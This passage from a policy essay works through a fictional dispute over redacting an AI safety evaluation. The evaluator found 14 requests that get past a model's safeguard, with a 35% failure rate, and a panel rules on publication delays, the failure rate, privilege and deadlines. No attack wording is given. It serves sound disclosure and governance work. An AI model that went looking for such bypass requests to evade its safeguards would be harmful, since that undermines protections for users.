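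If the expected harm from publishing the wording is close to the value lost by withholding it, the panel should prefer a short delay, because it can release the wording later but can't take it back once it is published. This argument is weaker for a long delay, because a withheld finding loses value as developers replace the model it describes. Waiting a year may have much the same effect as refusing publication.

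A passage published after a delay can also mislead readers if the safeguard has changed. The evaluator should state which version it tested and when the developer fixed the safeguard. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

The panel lets the evaluator publish the four requests that the developer no longer disputes and a summary of the methods behind the other ten. The evaluator can add the exact wording of eight of those ten once it has confirmed that the fix works. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators recommend how long a developer should have to fix a problem and later check whether it has done so.

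The last two requests also work on other companies' models, which the developer can't fix. The panel tells the evaluator to send them only to a government body named in the contract, and agrees to review the decision after 90 days. That body may be able to alert the other companies, but the public will learn nothing beyond the summary. The panel should therefore use this remedy only when a passage is dangerous and no single fix would make it safe.

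### The failure rate

The developer argues that publishing the 35% failure rate would encourage attackers. Someone who tried requests like the evaluator's would need about three attempts on average to succeed (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9). As a compromise, the developer offers to let the evaluator report a failure rate "between 25% and 50%".

An attacker who read that range would expect to need two to four attempts, which is hardly more discouraging than the exact figure. The range wouldn't improve security, so the panel lets the evaluator publish the exact figure.

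The developer could reply that readers wouldn't lose much either. With only 40 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 22% to 50%, even if the requests fairly represent the ones attackers would use. But the developer has to justify the cut, and showing that readers could manage without the number isn't enough.

The summary of the requests would also be less useful without the failure rate. Readers would know how people could get past the safeguard but not whether this happened in 1 or 14 of the 40 tests.

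### The date

The developer claims legal privilege for the date because it appears in an engineer's email to the company's lawyer. Privilege generally protects the email, but not every fact in it. The evaluator also found the date in a software fault log that engineers kept for their own use. The panel removes the email quotation but lets the evaluator cite the log for the date.

If the email had been the only source, the panel would probably have upheld the redaction. The evaluator could then have told readers that it was unable to disclose when the developer learned of the problem.

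The developer also argues that the date is irrelevant because nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may face pressure to leave out near misses for this reason, even when the near misses reveal an important weakness. The date shows that the developer had known about the flaw for 57 days without fixing it when the evaluator ran its tests. The developer suggests writing that it learned of the problem "before the evaluation", but this could mean only a day before. The panel rejects the change because the developer hasn't shown that the exact date would cause any harm on the list.

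### The number of training environments

The developer says the number 60 would help competitors estimate how many environments it uses in training. It treats that total as a trade secret, and its records show that only a small team knows the total. The evaluator replies that a sample reveals very little. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo Research, similarly consider training data sensitive mainly when a developer shares it in bulk.

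The checker finds that the real problem is another sentence in the draft, which gives the sample as 2% of the environments. Anyone could divide the sample size by that percentage to get the total (60 ÷ 0.02 = 3,000). Removing either number would prevent this, so the panel has to decide which one readers need more.

They need the 60 because the result's reliability depends mainly on sample size. With nine flawed environments out of 60, the 95% confidence interval for the share of flawed environments is about 8% to 26%. With 90 out of 600, the share would still be 15%, but the interval would be about 12% to 18%. Whether the sample covers 2% or 4% of the total makes little difference to the interval.

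The panel keeps the 60 and replaces "2%" with "less than 5%". Readers can now work out only that the developer has more than 1,200 environments. A range works here because it hides the exact figure, which would help competitors.

### The public note

The panel publishes a note of its rulings alongside the report.

| Disputed item | Developer's ground | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the 14 requests | Security | Four now; a summary of the rest now; eight in full after the fix; two to a government body only |
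| Failure rate | Security | Published in full |
| Date the developer learned of the problem | Legal privilege | Published from the fault log, without the email |
| Number of environments sampled | Trade secret | Published, with a less precise figure for the share sampled |

The note includes brief reasons and how long the panel took. Other developers can learn from it that citing security won't get a failure rate removed unless the number itself would help an attacker. The checker reads the note before publication because the explanation could reveal the secret. For example, if the panel wrote that it had changed "2%" to "less than 5%", readers could again calculate the total.

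The note also shows that the developer lost on the failure rate and the date. This may embarrass the developer, but the prospect of further embarrassment should discourage it from contesting similar items next time.

### How long the panel should have

The evaluator publishes the undisputed parts of the report on schedule and marks the four items as under review. This makes a delay less harmful, but readers still lack some of the most important results. Charnock and colleagues note that their quarterly reports would match the default interval in California's SB 53 for reporting assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. A ruling that takes most of a quarter would arrive just as the next report was due.

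AI models also lose their lead quickly. Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. In 2026 it found that 17 models had led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The table compares possible deadlines with a 49-day lead. The last column assumes that the evaluator starts on the day of release and needs AEF-1's 20 business days (28 calendar days), and that the dispute begins as soon as testing ends.

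| Deadline for a ruling | Share of a 91-day quarter | If the dispute starts on release day | If 28 days of testing come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5% | 44 days of the lead remain | 16 days remain |
| 30 days | 33% | 19 days remain | The lead ended 9 days earlier |
| 90 days | 99% | The lead ended 41 days earlier | The lead ended 69 days earlier |

The ten-day deadline in the fictional contract would leave 11 days after testing. Some models lead for much longer than the median. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and OpenAI's o1, the next longest, for 98. Epoch AI also counts every increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and notes that some leads would be moderately longer if it ignored these small increases.

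A finding about a model can still be useful after the model loses its lead, because customers may keep using it for months and its successor may have the same safeguard. But a customer choosing between new models would want to know about the failure before buying, and other developers would want to check their own safeguards before their next release.

Five days is probably enough to rule on a password, a customer's name or a figure that readers could recover by subtraction. Thirty days might be necessary if the panel has to find an outside expert, though it should still rule on the simpler items first. Ninety days is too long for a ruling, but it could be a sensible limit on how long a passage is withheld while a developer makes a difficult fix. These lengths are illustrative because, as Carlini told Stanford HAI, there are no settled disclosure rules.

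### If the panel misses its deadline

The contract has to specify what happens if day 10 passes without a ruling. Any default will give the side it favors a reason to delay the ruling if that side expects to lose.

| What happens automatically | Who gains from delay | How they could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes everything | The evaluator | Contest dozens of cuts at once, or answer questions slowly |
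| The disputed items stay out | The developer | Send thousands of pages of evidence, or challenge the panellists |
| The checker's version takes effect | Whichever side the checker favoured | Stall the panel after seeing the checker's advice |

Publishing the disputed items automatically when the panel is late protects the evaluator from delay, but a panellist's illness could then permanently expose a real secret. Withholding them until the panel rules avoids that risk but could keep a finding secret indefinitely. ISCAP takes the second approach. Under the rule in the eCFR, a document stays classified until a final decision, no matter how many deadlines the agency has missed, and the panel itself has no deadline.

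The checker's version is a better default for most items, because a neutral party has already looked for the smallest redaction that would work. In the fictional dispute, it would release the failure rate and the number of environments sampled, and hide the exact share. But a checker trained to spot disclosure risks may not be able to judge legal privilege, and might advise withholding the date until the panel has ruled. The developer would then benefit from any delay in ruling on the date, which may be the item that embarrasses it most.

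The parties could reduce this problem by giving a substitute panellist another five days to decide any item the checker couldn't assess. If the substitute was also late, the evaluator could publish the item unless it would help an attacker. Text that would help an attacker, such as the wording of the requests, would stay out until the fix was ready or the 30-day limit was reached. This would tempt a developer to call everything a security risk, so the checker should decide which items qualify.

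Neither side should benefit from its own lateness. If the evaluator takes three extra days to answer a question, the panel should get three extra days to rule. If the developer is late, the panel should rule on time with the evidence it has. A limit of ten pages of argument per item would also stop either side from giving the panel more than it can read.

The panel could also abuse the default by letting the deadline pass to avoid an unpopular decision. To discourage this, the public note should record any missed deadline and name the panellists responsible.
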